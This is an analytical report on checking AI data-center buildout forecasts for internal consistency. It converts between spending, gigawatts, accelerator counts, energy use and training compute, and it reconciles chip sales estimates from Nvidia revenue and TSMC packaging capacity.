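# Internal consistency checks for AI buildout projections

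## What does a buildout forecast commit itself to?

The AI buildout is the construction, in many countries, of data centers that train and run AI models, along with the chips and power supplies they need. Chip makers, banks, consultancies, energy agencies, utilities and AI companies all publish forecasts of it, but in different units. Chip makers count chips and revenue, banks count dollars, utilities count gigawatts, energy agencies count terawatt-hours, and researchers who study AI models count the arithmetic operations used to train one.

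Each chip has a price, draws a certain amount of power and performs a certain number of operations per second, so a spending forecast also implies a forecast of chips, gigawatts and electricity. Anyone with the conversion rates can work out these figures and check whether they are consistent.

### Equipment and units

An accelerator is a chip package for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Each package holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins dies and memory in a process called CoWoS, the best-known kind of advanced packaging. A server combines several accelerators, commonly four or eight, with ordinary processors and networking. A data center is the building or campus that houses the servers and supplies them with power and cooling. The largest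 buyers are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle). Their spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived equipment is called capital expenditure, or capex.

Accelerators differ widely in speed, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. The research organization Epoch AI converts every chip in its *AI Chip Sales* database into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100e.

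Gigawatts (GW) measure the rate at which equipment draws electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure the total it uses over time. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year (8,760 hours) is 8.76 TWh. Data centers rarely draw their full rated power, so converting rated power to annual energy also requires multiplying by the load factor, which is average power over the year divided by rated power.

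A power rating can cover the chip, the server, all IT equipment or the whole facility. Thermal design power (TDP) is the maximum sustained draw of the chip alone. To estimate facility power from TDP, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and other computing equipment outside the servers, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and conversion losses. A GPU with a TDP of 100 watts therefore corresponds to 153 watts of server power, 174 watts of IT power and 244 watts of facility power. The factor of 1.4 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of facility power to IT power, at peak load. Yearly averages are lower. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, gives a modeled average of 1.145 for US facilities that serve AI equipment.

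The installed base is all the equipment in service at a given date, and annual additions are the equipment that enters service during a year. Next year's base equals this year's base plus additions minus retirements. Smith and colleagues assume that an accelerated server lasts five years on average, so adding up shipments from 2023 to 2030 to get the 2030 base would count a good deal of retired equipment.

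### The chain of conversions

Four formulas connect the units:

- capex = gigawatts × cost per gigawatt
- accelerators = IT power ÷ IT watts per accelerator
- energy per year = rated power × load factor × 8,760 hours
- training compute = accelerators × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

The formulas for capex, accelerators and energy each have three terms, and any two determine the third. A forecast that gives total dollars and total gigawatts therefore implies a cost per gigawatt, which readers can compare with that of actual projects.

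*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW. Those totals imply $100,000 and 4,500 watts per chip, and $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt. In the cost model behind its data center database, Epoch AI estimates servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The 2030 projection is about 15% below that figure, so the three totals are compatible, at least on cost.

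The result of the energy formula depends heavily on the load factor. Smith and colleagues' central projection has US data centers using 649 TWh in 2030, which is an average draw of 74 GW over 8,760 hours. They assume that data centers use 50% of their grid connection capacity on average, so this requires 148 GW of capacity. In another case they model, AI servers work harder and use more power when idle. Consumption is a fifth higher, at 782 TWh, but capacity is still 148 GW because the load factor rises to 60%.

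Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) calculates it by multiplying GPU time by the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that peak achieved. In its example, a small language model took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second and half of peak speed, that is 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The fraction of peak is uncertain, since language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60%, a threefold range, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

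### Where false contradictions come from

Many apparent conflicts between forecasts disappear once the units are clear. The most common confusion is between IT power and facility power. McKinsey's *Powering AI* projects 121 GW of US data center IT demand in 2030, and also about 120 GW of new total power demand by then. The first figure is the whole installed base in IT power. The second is only the growth, measured in facility power, and is equivalent to 84 GW of new IT load. The two figures are consistent. Subtracting 84 from 121 leaves a starting base of 37 GW, which reaches 122 GW after five years at McKinsey's growth rate of 27% a year.

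Two figures based on Epoch AI's own data disagree more sharply. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would take about 30 GW, while The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, a news report on the same sales database, gives "over 10 gigawatts". Epoch multiplied chip TDP by 2.5 to get 30 GW, so the chips alone account for 12 GW. The news report almost certainly gave the power of the chips alone.

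Chip counts can be ambiguous because Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that in March 2025 the company announced it would count dies from its Rubin generation onward, so a rack with 72 packages became the "NVL144". By January 2026 Nvidia had gone back to counting packages and the rack was the NVL72 again, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Packages of the preceding Blackwell generation also hold two dies, so when Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, reports 6 million Blackwell GPUs shipped in four quarters, the number of accelerators is 6 million if "GPU" means a package and 3 million if it means a die. The term "GB200" is even more ambiguous. It is the name of a module with two GPUs, and "GB200 NVL72" is a rack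 with 72 of them, but in Epoch AI's experience a phrase like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs, not 50,000 racks, which would hold 3.6 million.

Peak speed can mislead in a similar way. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's headline figure is double that, 1,979 trillion, because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips half the numbers and that, according to Patel and colleagues, nobody uses. But 1,979 trillion is also the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, and Epoch uses that figure for H100e. An estimate for 16-bit training that uses the 1,979 trillion figure from the data sheet can therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

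When a forecast is in dollars, the usual ambiguity is the period it covers. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put combined revenue from Blackwell and Rubin at $500 billion over the next five quarters. The company's finance team then corrected him, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*. The $500 billion covered 2025 and 2026 together, which is $250 billion a year instead of $400 billion. Fiscal years can also cause dating errors. Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on January 26, 2025, Epoch AI notes, so nearly all of it fell in calendar 2024. Its data center revenue was $115.3 billion that fiscal year and $47.5 billion the year before, so misdating revenue by one year can change the figure by a factor of 2.4. Chip revenue is also only part of capex, since buyers pay for servers, networks and buildings too.

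Announced capacity is far larger than the capacity that will be switched on. Developers file the same project with several utilities to see which can connect it first. McKinsey found that requests for large grid connections in the United States totaled nine times its projected growth in demand to 2030, and that even contracted and high-confidence projects totaled twice that growth. American Electric Power Ohio's queue shrank from 30 GW to 5.64 GW after the utility introduced a special tariff for large customers. Chips also start operating some time after delivery, and Epoch AI's sales figures count them on delivery.

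Geography and scope need the same attention. Of the main energy forecasts described in Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, Berkeley Lab's covers the United States, the one from the International Energy Agency (IEA) extends a similar method to the world, and the one from the research institute EPRI is based on existing and announced US construction projects. All of them include ordinary data centers, which store files and run websites. In McKinsey's *Data center demands*, AI accounts for 44 GW of the world's 82 GW of capacity demand in 2025, so someone who compared the 82 GW with AI chip sales would wrongly conclude that nearly half the chips were missing.

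### How large a gap has to be

Two methods of estimating the same quantity will give different answers even when their units match. The gap ratio is the larger answer divided by the smaller. Epoch AI had six sources on the power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, including counts of cooling equipment and chips. The sources' estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, a gap ratio of 1.37 at one of the best-documented AI sites in the world. An analyst can estimate training compute from the hardware, or by multiplying the number of active model parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. Erben and colleagues report that these two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when some inputs are guesses.

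Whether a given gap means anything depends on the uncertainty in the inputs. The conversions are products, and errors in a product combine through their logarithms. If the true value of each factor lies within a multiple f₁, f₂, f₃ of its estimate, and the errors are independent, then

ln(combined error) = √[(ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²].

If n independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of f, their product is uncertain by a factor of f raised to the square root of n. Three factors, each good to within 1.3×, therefore give a product good to within 1.3^1.73, or about 1.6×. This is less than 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 = 2.2 because three independent errors are seldom all large and in the same direction. A gap smaller than 1.6× does not refute the forecast.

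When the errors are unequal, the largest one accounts for most of the combined error. Errors of 1.1×, 1.3× and 1.5× combine to 1.64×, and eliminating the 1.1× error would only reduce this to 1.62×. In practice, an error of 1.3× is fairly good. Epoch AI's chip sales figures have 90% intervals of roughly 1.5× in either direction. Its estimates of IT power at individual sites fall within 1.4× of the truth 80% of the time, which is about 1.5× at the 90% level if the errors are lognormal.

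The rule assumes that errors are independent. If they move together, the range is wider than the formula gives. Smith and colleagues found that 15% fewer accelerator shipments would lower US data center consumption in 2030 from 649 to 578 TWh, and that a four-year server life would lower it to 590 TWh. If the two are treated as independent errors, the low end is about 559 TWh; if both happen in full, it is about 525 TWh. Their published range of 521 to 843 TWh combines every extreme in this way, though they consider it unlikely that all of them would occur together.

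Shared inputs make agreement between estimates look better than it is. Smith and colleagues explain that market analysts often estimate total accelerator revenue first, then divide by an assumed average price to get the number of chips. Comparing that chip count with the revenue only recovers the price the analysts assumed. A gap ratio is informative to the extent that the two estimates use different evidence.

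### Three verdicts, and what a pass is worth

A forecast *holds* if the gap ratio is within the combined uncertainty of the inputs. It *holds on one reading* if the ratio is within that uncertainty only when a unit or a date has one particular meaning. It *fails* if the ratio is outside that uncertainty on every reasonable reading.

A projection from the Uptime Institute, which studies data center operations, illustrates the middle verdict. Uptime projected that generative AI would reach 5 GW of IT load by the end of 2025, double the level a year earlier, and gave the corresponding annualized consumption as around 38 TWh at a PUE of 1.3. But 5 GW × 1.3 × 8,760 hours is 57 TWh, a gap ratio of 1.5. Uncertain inputs cannot explain the gap, because Uptime supplied all of them. If 38 TWh is instead the electricity used during 2025, while the load rose from 2.5 to 5 GW, the average load was about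 3.7 GW and the formula gives 42 TWh. The gap ratio is then 1.1, so the projection holds only on that reading.

A plan fails outright when no choice of units makes its figures consistent. Suppose a developer promised 10 GW of AI data centers for $50 billion in total. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, they would cost $300 billion, with about $95 billion going to buildings and electrical equipment before any servers. The developer's two figures cannot both come true, but the check does not show which is wrong.

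Passing these checks is much weaker evidence about a forecast than failing them. The formulas are all proportional, so multiplying every total by ten leaves the ratios unchanged, and a 2030 supercomputer with 20 million chips, $2 trillion of hardware and 90 GW would pass just as one with 2 million chips does. Supply, money and the grid limit the scale. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* judged that the smaller one's chips and funding could likely be found, but that its 9 GW was beyond any existing industrial facility. Internally consistent forecasts can also contradict each other. In early 2025 the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues, who describe the IEA's method as broadly consistent with theirs, now project 649 TWh. The difference comes mainly from assumptions about how many servers and accelerators will ship.

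## How many accelerators can a gigawatt run?

A site that can draw one gigawatt can run 490,000 to 570,000 Nvidia H100s. Dividing a gigawatt by the chip's 700-watt TDP gives 1.43 million, but that leaves out the power used by the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling.

### From the chip to the building

The first step is the server, which adds ordinary processors, network cards, storage and fans. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the power per GPU of the most common server for each chip. An H100 in an eight-GPU server accounts for 1,275 watts, or 1.82 times its TDP. A GB200 GPU in a 72-GPU rack accounts for 1,833 watts, or 1.53 times its TDP of 1,200 watts.

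Multiplying server power per GPU by 1.14, Epoch's factor for IT equipment outside the servers, gives 1,453 watts of IT power for the H100 and 2,090 for the GB200 GPU. The 1.14 comes from Nvidia's reference design for GB200 clusters, in which Nvidia rates a unit of eight racks (576 GPUs) at 1.2 MW, or 2,083 watts per GPU. The close match with 2,090 therefore doesn't independently confirm the factor. Epoch's 90% range for it is 1.00 to 1.35.

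For the last step, converting IT power to facility power, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. At those values, an H100 needs 1,744 to 2,035 watts of facility power, and a GB200 GPU needs 2,508 to 2,926.

One gigawatt of IT power runs 688,000 H100s at 1,453 W each, or 478,000 GB200 GPUs at 2,090 W each. Each GB200 GPU equals 2.53 H100e, so the GB200 fleet has 1.2 million H100e. That is 76% more computing capacity than the H100 fleet, with 30% fewer chips.

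One gigawatt of facility power at a PUE of 1.4 leaves 714 MW for IT equipment, enough to run 491,000 H100s or 342,000 GB200 GPUs (865,000 H100e). At a PUE of 1.2, it leaves 833 MW, enough for 573,000 H100s or 399,000 GB200 GPUs (just over a million H100e).

Colossus, the pair of SpaceX campuses near Memphis, is a good test of these figures because the company has disclosed both its chips and its power. Epoch AI estimates that by April 2026 the two sites had 200,000 H100-generation GPUs, 140,000 GB200 GPUs and 110,000 of the GB200's successor, the GB300, which needs 1,944 watts at the server. Multiplying each count by its IT watts gives 291, 293 and 244 MW, or 827 MW in total before rounding. SpaceX reported a "nameplate" capacity of 1.0 GW at the end of March. If that is facility power, it implies a PUE of 1.21. If it is IT power, the factor for equipment outside the servers would have to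 be 1.38 instead of 1.14, just above the top of Epoch's range. The figures are therefore consistent only if the 1.0 GW is facility power.

### Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's newer chips

Amazon has not published power specifications for Trainium2, so Epoch uses the data centers that house it to estimate that each chip needs about 871 watts of IT power. A gigawatt can run 1.15 million of these chips. Each is only 0.66 H100e, so together they provide 754,000 H100e, just 10% more than the same power would provide with H100s.

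The H100e that a gigawatt provides is harder to estimate for Google's Ironwood (TPUv7). ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reports 9,216 chips, 42.5 exaflops of 8-bit computing (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) and 10 MW for the largest system, or 2.33 H100e and 1,085 watts per chip. If the 10 MW covers all the IT equipment, a gigawatt provides 2.1 million H100e. If it covers only the chips, Epoch's factor of 1.74 for servers and other equipment raises the power per chip to 1,890 watts, and a gigawatt provides 1.2 million. The 10 MW could also be an operating limit that Google enforces. Makhija's *TPU Rack Overview* (2025) describes a cap that stops jobs from exceeding the power the data center has set aside, with bursts above the baseline rating lasting about 100 milliseconds. A forecast that relies on Ironwood should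 give both values.

The TPU 8t, Google's 2026 training chip, has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The headline figure of 121 exaflops for 9,600 TPU 8t chips is for 4-bit operations. Chips usually run 8-bit operations at half the 4-bit rate, which would give about 60 exaflops, or 1.4 times Ironwood's 42.5 rather than 2.8 times.

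The power needed per Rubin GPU depends on the server. Nvidia lists 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for each Rubin GPU, without sparsity, which is 8.84 H100e. For the 72-GPU rack, Nvidia gives a TDP of 227 kW at the highest power setting, or 3,153 watts per GPU. Applying the factor of 1.14 brings this to 3,594 watts of IT power, so a gigawatt runs 278,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.46 million H100e. NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of eight-GPU Rubin servers that holds 64 GPUs and draws about 225 kW, or 3,516 watts per GPU before adding equipment outside the rack.

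*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allots 5 MW to every 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or 4,340 watts each. The 16 racks holding those GPUs draw 227 kW apiece, or 3.63 MW together, so total power is 1.38 times rack power. This is close to the 1.37 obtained by multiplying Epoch's overhead factors of 1.14 for IT equipment and 1.2 for a hyperscaler's cooling.

Nvidia's specification page puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW "AI factory", or 2,500 watts each. Supermicro's figure is 1.74 times as high. Most of the gap comes from MaxLPS, Nvidia's name for a combination of site design and software that shifts unused power from one rack to another, so that the operator does not have to reserve the maximum for every rack at once. Nvidia projects that this fits up to 40% more GPUs into the same power. The rest comes from overhead, for which Nvidia assumes a PUE of 1.1.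 One megawatt ÷ 1.1 ÷ 3,153 watts per GPU is 288 GPUs, and 40% more is 404, close to the 400 per megawatt that Nvidia quotes. This calculation leaves no power for switches outside the racks.

So the 40,000 figure holds only if a site mostly answers user requests (inference), uses MaxLPS and can cool its racks with water at 45°C. Nvidia's tests give some support for the inference part, since Rubin racks kept their throughput when the power reserved for each fell from 136 to 101 kW, both far below 227 kW. But Nvidia describes the 400 per megawatt as illustrative, says its testing of Rubin is still in progress, and expects less headroom in training. Cooling also depends on climate. A site in Arizona may need chillers in the hottest weather, while one in Ireland may need only some extra cooling for part of the year. Until operators report results from working sites, about 4,300 watts per GPU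 is the safer planning figure, with 2,500 as the optimistic end.

The table compares the chips. The last column uses a PUE of 1.4 for the low end and 1.2 for the high end, except in the MaxLPS row, which uses Nvidia's 1.1.

| Accelerator | IT watts each | H100e each | Accelerators per GW of IT power | H100e per GW of IT power | H100e per GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 688,000 | 0.69 million | 0.49–0.57 million |
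| Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 1,148,000 | 0.75 million | 0.54–0.63 million |
| GB200 GPU | 2,090 | 2.53 | 478,000 | 1.21 million | 0.86–1.01 million |
| GB300 GPU | 2,217 | 2.53 | 451,000 | 1.14 million | 0.82–0.95 million |
| Ironwood, if 10 MW is chips only | 1,890 | 2.33 | 529,000 | 1.23 million | 0.88–1.03 million |
| Ironwood, if 10 MW is all IT | 1,085 | 2.33 | 922,000 | 2.15 million | 1.53–1.79 million |
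| Rubin, full rack rating | 3,594 | 8.84 | 278,000 | 2.46 million | 1.76–2.05 million |
| Rubin, with MaxLPS | 2,273 | 8.84 | 440,000 | 3.89 million | 3.54 million |

### Two times TDP, or two and a half?

Analysts often skip the steps and multiply TDP by a single number. Epoch AI used 2.5 for its 30 GW estimate of all the chips sold through 2025, but the guide to its chip sales data describes a data center's power draw as "roughly twice" the total TDP of its chips.

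For GB200 systems, the server and IT factors multiply to 1.53 × 1.14 = 1.74, so a multiplier of 2.0 requires a PUE of 1.15, and 2.5 requires 1.43. The lower PUE is almost the same as the yearly average of 1.145 for AI facilities in the 2026 Berkeley Lab study by Smith and colleagues. The higher one is close to the peak PUE of 1.4 that Epoch uses for non-hyperscaler data centers.

The two multipliers differ partly because one describes average cooling and the other describes cooling on the hottest day. Operators size cooling equipment for the worst hour of the year, and the power they reserve for it goes unused most of the time. In a representative budget for a 100 MW site, Nvidia sets aside 20 MW for facility overhead, which implies a planning PUE of 1.25. Peak cooling and planning margins can thus raise the PUE from 1.15 to about 1.25, which is less than half of the increase needed to reach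 1.43.

The remainder reflects the kind of building. Epoch AI got 1.4 by averaging 1.44, from the Uptime Institute, and 1.35, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The first figure is for a sample of data centers above 30 MW, and the second is for a typical colocation site, where a landlord rents out space for other companies' servers. Neither figure measures peak PUE at a large AI campus. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025, and Epoch expects peaks to be only slightly higher than averages.

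The two multipliers differ by a factor of 1.25, which is within the uncertainty of the inputs. The choice between them depends on who runs the site. Multiplying 1.74 by a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2 gives 2.1, and multiplying it by other operators' 1.4 gives 2.4. For a mix of operators, the multiplier is about 2.3, using the ratio of 1.30 in Epoch AI's database of 96 AI data centers, which has 19.6 GW of facility power for 15.1 GW of IT power.

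Using one multiplier for every chip generation causes a larger error. The server factor is 1.82 for the H100 and 1.53 for the GB200. For Rubin it is about 1.37 if the GPU's TDP is 2,300 watts, as *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* (Tom's Hardware) reported. With the same 1.14 and a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the full multiplier is 2.5 to 2.9 for the H100, 2.1 to 2.4 for the GB200 and 1.9 to 2.2 for Rubin. Under these assumptions, a multiplier of 2.5 for all chips would underestimate the power that many H100 sites need and overestimate it for every Rubin site.

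The H100 figures may be slightly high, since the 1.14 may not apply in full to that generation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its older database of GPU clusters, treats the 1.82 as already covering switches and storage and multiplies it by an average PUE of about 1.14 to get 2.1.

### Why computing per gigawatt keeps rising

A gigawatt of IT power supports 0.69 million H100e with H100s, 1.21 million with GB200 GPUs and 2.46 million with Rubin GPUs at full rack rating. Most of the increase comes from the chips, which perform more operations per watt in each generation. A GB200 GPU does 2.53 times the H100's work on 1.71 times the power, or 1.48 times as much work per watt. Lower server overhead multiplies that by 1.19, for a total gain of 1.76 times. From GB200 to Rubin, the chip improves by a factor of about 1.8 and the server by about 1.1.

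Not every new product provides more computing per gigawatt. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but needs 6% more power, so it provides slightly less.

The size of the gain also depends on the number format. Rubin performs 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, 4.0 times the H100's 989 trillion, compared with 8.84 times for 8-bit operations. Measured in 16-bit operations, a gigawatt of Rubin equals about 1.1 million H100s, slightly less than a gigawatt of GB200 GPUs if those run 16-bit operations at half their 8-bit rate. Epoch believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so the larger gain applies to those runs. Estimating the compute of a 16-bit training run from H100e overstates Rubin's contribution by a factor of 2.2.

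A forecast that keeps H100e per gigawatt fixed understates future computing if it starts from gigawatts, and overstates the power required if it starts from computing. For example, 10 million H100e of new capacity takes 14.5 GW of IT power with H100s, 8.3 GW with GB200 GPUs and 4.1 GW with Rubin.

The error grows with time. For systems several years away, Epoch assumes that operations per watt will keep improving by a factor of 1.26 a year, which compounds to 3.2 over five years. If operators add 10 GW of IT power every year for five years, the additions total 61 million H100e at the GB200's fixed 1.21 million H100e per gigawatt. If the yearly improvement starts in the first year, they total 128 million, or 2.1 times as much.

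Applying the newest chip's ratio to equipment already in service causes the opposite error, because older chips stay in use for years. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.95 GW of IT power and 1.74 million H100e, or about 0.89 million H100e per gigawatt. Assuming that all of this power ran GB200 GPUs would give 2.4 million H100e, and assuming that it all ran H100s would give 1.3 million.

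## How many accelerators have been sold?

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold accelerators with more computing capacity than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Running all these accelerators at once would take about 30 GW of facility power. Both figures are estimates, because the makers rarely publish unit counts. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue every quarter, so analysts use that revenue to estimate how many chips it sold.

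### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales starts with the company's data center revenue and subtracts networking revenue, which leaves "compute" revenue. It subtracts another 1–5% for software and cloud rental, then splits the rest among chip types, based mostly on what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls. It then divides the revenue for each chip type by an estimated average price.

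For example, Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was $51.2 billion, of which $43.0 billion was compute, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Taking off 3% for software and cloud leaves $41.7 billion. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, the Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion from the H100 and H200 and about $50 million from the H20, a slower chip made for China. The remaining $39.7 billion came from Blackwell, the next generation. Epoch assigns two-thirds of Blackwell revenue to the GB300 and one-third to the GB200. At the midpoint prices in the table below, that is 613,000 GB300 GPUs and 355,000 GB200 GPUs, or about 970,000 in total.

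| Accelerator | Epoch's price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (the generation before Hopper), 2022–23 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| GB200 GPU | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300 GPU | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

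Price is the least certain input. Nvidia sells some GPUs on their own and others inside servers or racks, and analysts disagree about what a rack costs. SemiAnalysis put a 72-GPU GB200 rack at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price counts as networking revenue and part goes to other companies that assemble racks, so Epoch set its GPU price range lower than most rack prices imply.

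The method works less well for other makers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's earnings. It estimates the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. Epoch relies mainly on Amazon's own disclosure of Trainium2 volumes for Amazon, and on analysts' counts for Huawei. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least in its Amazon figures.

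### Huang's totals

In late 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion, and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, through October 2025, excluding China in both cases. Epoch interprets the 6 million as a count of dies, which makes 3 million accelerators at two dies each.

Nvidia's revenue supports the reading that it sold 3 million Blackwell packages rather than 6 million. The company had $111.0 billion of compute revenue in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter before that. Even if all $122 billion had come from Blackwell, 6 million packages would have sold for about $20,000 each, less than the lowest price Epoch derived from production costs, $22,800. Three million packages would have sold for at most $41,000 each, which fits the reported prices.

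Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs, compared with Huang's 4 million (a gap ratio of 1.08), and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, compared with his 3 million (a gap ratio of 1.18). The totals, 6.84 and 7 million, differ by only 2% because the model's estimate is higher than Huang's figure for Hopper and lower for Blackwell.

The revenue figures match less well than the chip counts. Epoch's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion of revenue, not $100 billion. Rounding could explain some of the difference, and so could servers that Nvidia sold along with the GPUs. The L40, a cheaper data center GPU that Epoch's model ignores, is another possible explanation, but it would need close to $20 billion of sales, and one analyst forecast only $2–3 billion for 2023.

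Epoch may also have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. At its midpoint prices, the missing 460,000 Blackwell GPUs are worth about $18 billion. Moving that amount from Hopper to Blackwell would close the Blackwell gap and leave Hopper with $108 billion, or $27,000 for each of Huang's 4 million GPUs. This would resolve both discrepancies, but Epoch thinks Nvidia's comments on the split were specific enough to make an error of this size unlikely.

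Lower Blackwell prices are the other likely cause. Epoch's 2.54 million GPUs are worth about $100 billion at its midpoint prices. The same total spread over 3 million GPUs is $33,400 each, which is at the bottom of Epoch's range for the GB200 and below its range for the GB300. That price falls within HSBC's separate estimate of $30,000–35,000 per GPU for the GB200 module, without the rest of the rack. Sales of cheaper Blackwell models outside the 72-GPU racks would also lower the average.

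Blackwell is a better test of the method than Hopper, since Epoch raised its 2024 and 2025 Hopper prices partly because of Huang's disclosure, which accounts for some of the agreement on Hopper. Both gaps are still well within the model's uncertainty of about 1.5× in either direction, so the revenue method passes this check.

### Counting from the packaging line

Nearly every leading accelerator is packaged with TSMC's CoWoS process, so packaging capacity provides a second way to count accelerators. The count is wafers × packages per wafer × yield, the share of packages that work. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in *Joule*, applied this formula to 2023 and 2024.

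He started from analysts' estimates that TSMC could process 327,400 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and that Nvidia used 48% of them, or about 158,000. He assigned 43,000 of these to Blackwell, leaving 115,059 for Hopper. At 29 packages per wafer and a yield of nearly 100%, that makes 3.34 million Hopper GPUs. For 2023 he assumed that Nvidia split its wafers equally between Hopper and the older A100 generation, which gives about 800,000 GPUs of each.

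The revenue method gives a 2024 figure to compare with his. Nvidia's compute revenue from February 2024 to January 2025 was $102.3 billion, or $99.2 billion excluding software and cloud. Subtracting $11 billion for Blackwell and $12 billion for about a million H20s leaves $76.2 billion, enough for 2.7 million H100s and H200s at $28,200 each. Adding back the H20s, which use the same packaging, brings the Hopper total to 3.7 million, for a gap ratio of 1.11.

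The two methods also agree on Blackwell in 2024, but only if each wafer produced seven packages, as de Vries-Gao assumed. He got 301,000 GPUs, and dividing $11 billion by $37,200 gives 296,000. Morgan Stanley had estimated 14 packages per wafer, which would double his count. He chose the lower number because Nvidia and TSMC were struggling with the yield of a new version of CoWoS.

For 2025, Epoch AI compared the components implied by its chip counts with world supply. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into processor dies. Most advanced logic wafers become other kinds of chip, so they are a poor guide to the number of accelerators.

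The comparison is only partly independent because the chip counts come from the revenue model, but the packaging supply figures come from elsewhere. If actual sales had been much more than 10% above the model's figures, the four companies would have needed more packaging than existed.

Huang's higher Blackwell count can fit under that cap. At 14 packages per wafer, 460,000 more GPUs would take 33,000 wafers, about 5% of the 580,000 to 625,000 that Epoch estimates were available. At seven per wafer, they would take 66,000, more than the four companies left unused, but yields had probably improved a good deal by then.

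The methods also count chips at different times. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a sale, but some finished chips wait much longer. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, probably intended for China, at the end of 2025. Those chips used packaging capacity and memory but don't appear in sales figures.

### From chips to gigawatts

Epoch AI's 30 GW figure is the total TDP of the chips sold from 2022 through 2025, about 12 GW, multiplied by 2.5. The multiplier of 2.3 for a mix of operators would give 28 GW.

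Several of Epoch's choices affect the total slightly. It extrapolated part of the last quarter of 2025 from earlier growth, left out small makers such as Cerebras and Groq, and did not subtract retired chips. Because sales have grown quickly, chips old enough to retire make up little of the total. The 30 GW is the power all the chips would need at full load, including any their owners had not installed.

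De Vries-Gao's packaging method implies about 35 GW of facility power, which is 1.18 times Epoch's figure. His published projection is lower, at 23 GW by the end of 2025 for AI systems built from 2023 through 2025, because it is an average draw. He assumed that the equipment runs at 65% of its rated power and that the PUE is 1.2, so dividing 23 GW by 0.65 gives the facility power at full rated load.

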